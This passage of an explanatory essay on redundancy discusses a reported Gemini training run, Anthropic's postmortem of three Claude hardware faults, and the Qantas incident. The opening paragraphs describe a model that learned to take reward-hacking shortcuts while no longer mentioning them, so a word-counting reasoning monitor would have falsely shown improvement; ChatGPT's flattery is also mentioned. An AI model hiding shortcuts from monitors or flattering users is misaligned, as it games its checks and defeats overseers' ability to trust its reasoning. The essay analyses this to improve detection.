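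Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

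A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, and a hundred identical monitors would have shown the same. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, which gave the opposite result. Comparing the two measures helped because the penalty had distorted one much more than the other. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so it provides little evidence about how often Google's released models hide shortcuts.

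In all three cases, the copies would have accurately preserved the wrong objective. The older rocket software had the same problem, since a perfect copy would have included an assumption that no longer held. The mistakes in training came to light when the result was checked, by a person or a measurement, against a different standard. That standard did not inherit the error because it did not come from the faulty reward.

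### Faults on some of the machines that run Claude

Comparing copies could have helped with several faults that Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware: Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse:

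| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's software sent requests to the wrong servers | Servers set up for unusually long inputs | Worse answers to some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | TPUs | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, contained a bug | TPUs | The model sometimes could not choose the most probable next token |

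The third fault arose from rounding. Two parts of the calculation should have identified the same token as most probable, but one used 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit numbers. When their results differed, the software could discard the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and its removal exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

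None of these faults changed what Claude had learned in training. If engineers had given the same text to a TPU and a GPU and compared the next-token probabilities, a large difference could have revealed the second and third faults. Comparing finished answers would have worked less well, because healthy machines can also produce different text. Comparing types of chip might have missed the first fault, so engineers would have needed to compare servers with different settings.

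Running three kinds of hardware also made the problem harder to diagnose. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug could also appear or disappear depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. Different platforms are therefore most useful if engineers systematically compare them on the same inputs. Even this comparison would not have caught a problem like ChatGPT's flattery, because all three platforms would have run the same flattering model.

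### Faults that redundancy stopped

All these reports exist because something went wrong. Suppose one aircraft design stops 10 faults for every one that causes an accident, and another stops 10,000. After one accident each, the two reports could look much the same.

The Qantas investigation offers rare evidence about the missing cases. The ATSB found that the type of unit involved had produced the same kind of fault three times in 128 million hours of operation, and in the other two cases the aircraft did not pitch down. Redundancy may have prevented an accident both times, but there are other possible explanations. The spikes may not have come 1.2 seconds apart, and Airbus had given pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault before the last of the three cases. Two of the three faults occurred in the same unit, two years apart, so a few unusually vulnerable units may cause most such faults,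 as a few faulty GPUs did at ByteDance.

The accident was also the only known case in 28 million flight hours in which this weakness made an aircraft pitch down. With only one case, the true rate could be from about once in 5 million hours to once in a billion. These figures don't show how many other faults the comparison logic stopped, since investigators may never learn of a fault that has no effect on the flight.

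AI failures are even less well documented. Companies decide which mistakes to publish, and they have less reason to describe a bad reward that a routine check caught before training began. Unusual mistakes like the reversed sign also attract more attention than ordinary ones. These cases therefore show that a wrong objective can reach every copy, but not what proportion of corrupted objectives do.

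Companies could collect the missing numbers by logging every disagreement between copies, including those that a vote settled without harm. They could also plant known mistakes, such as a reversed reward in a small test run, and count how many their checks catch.
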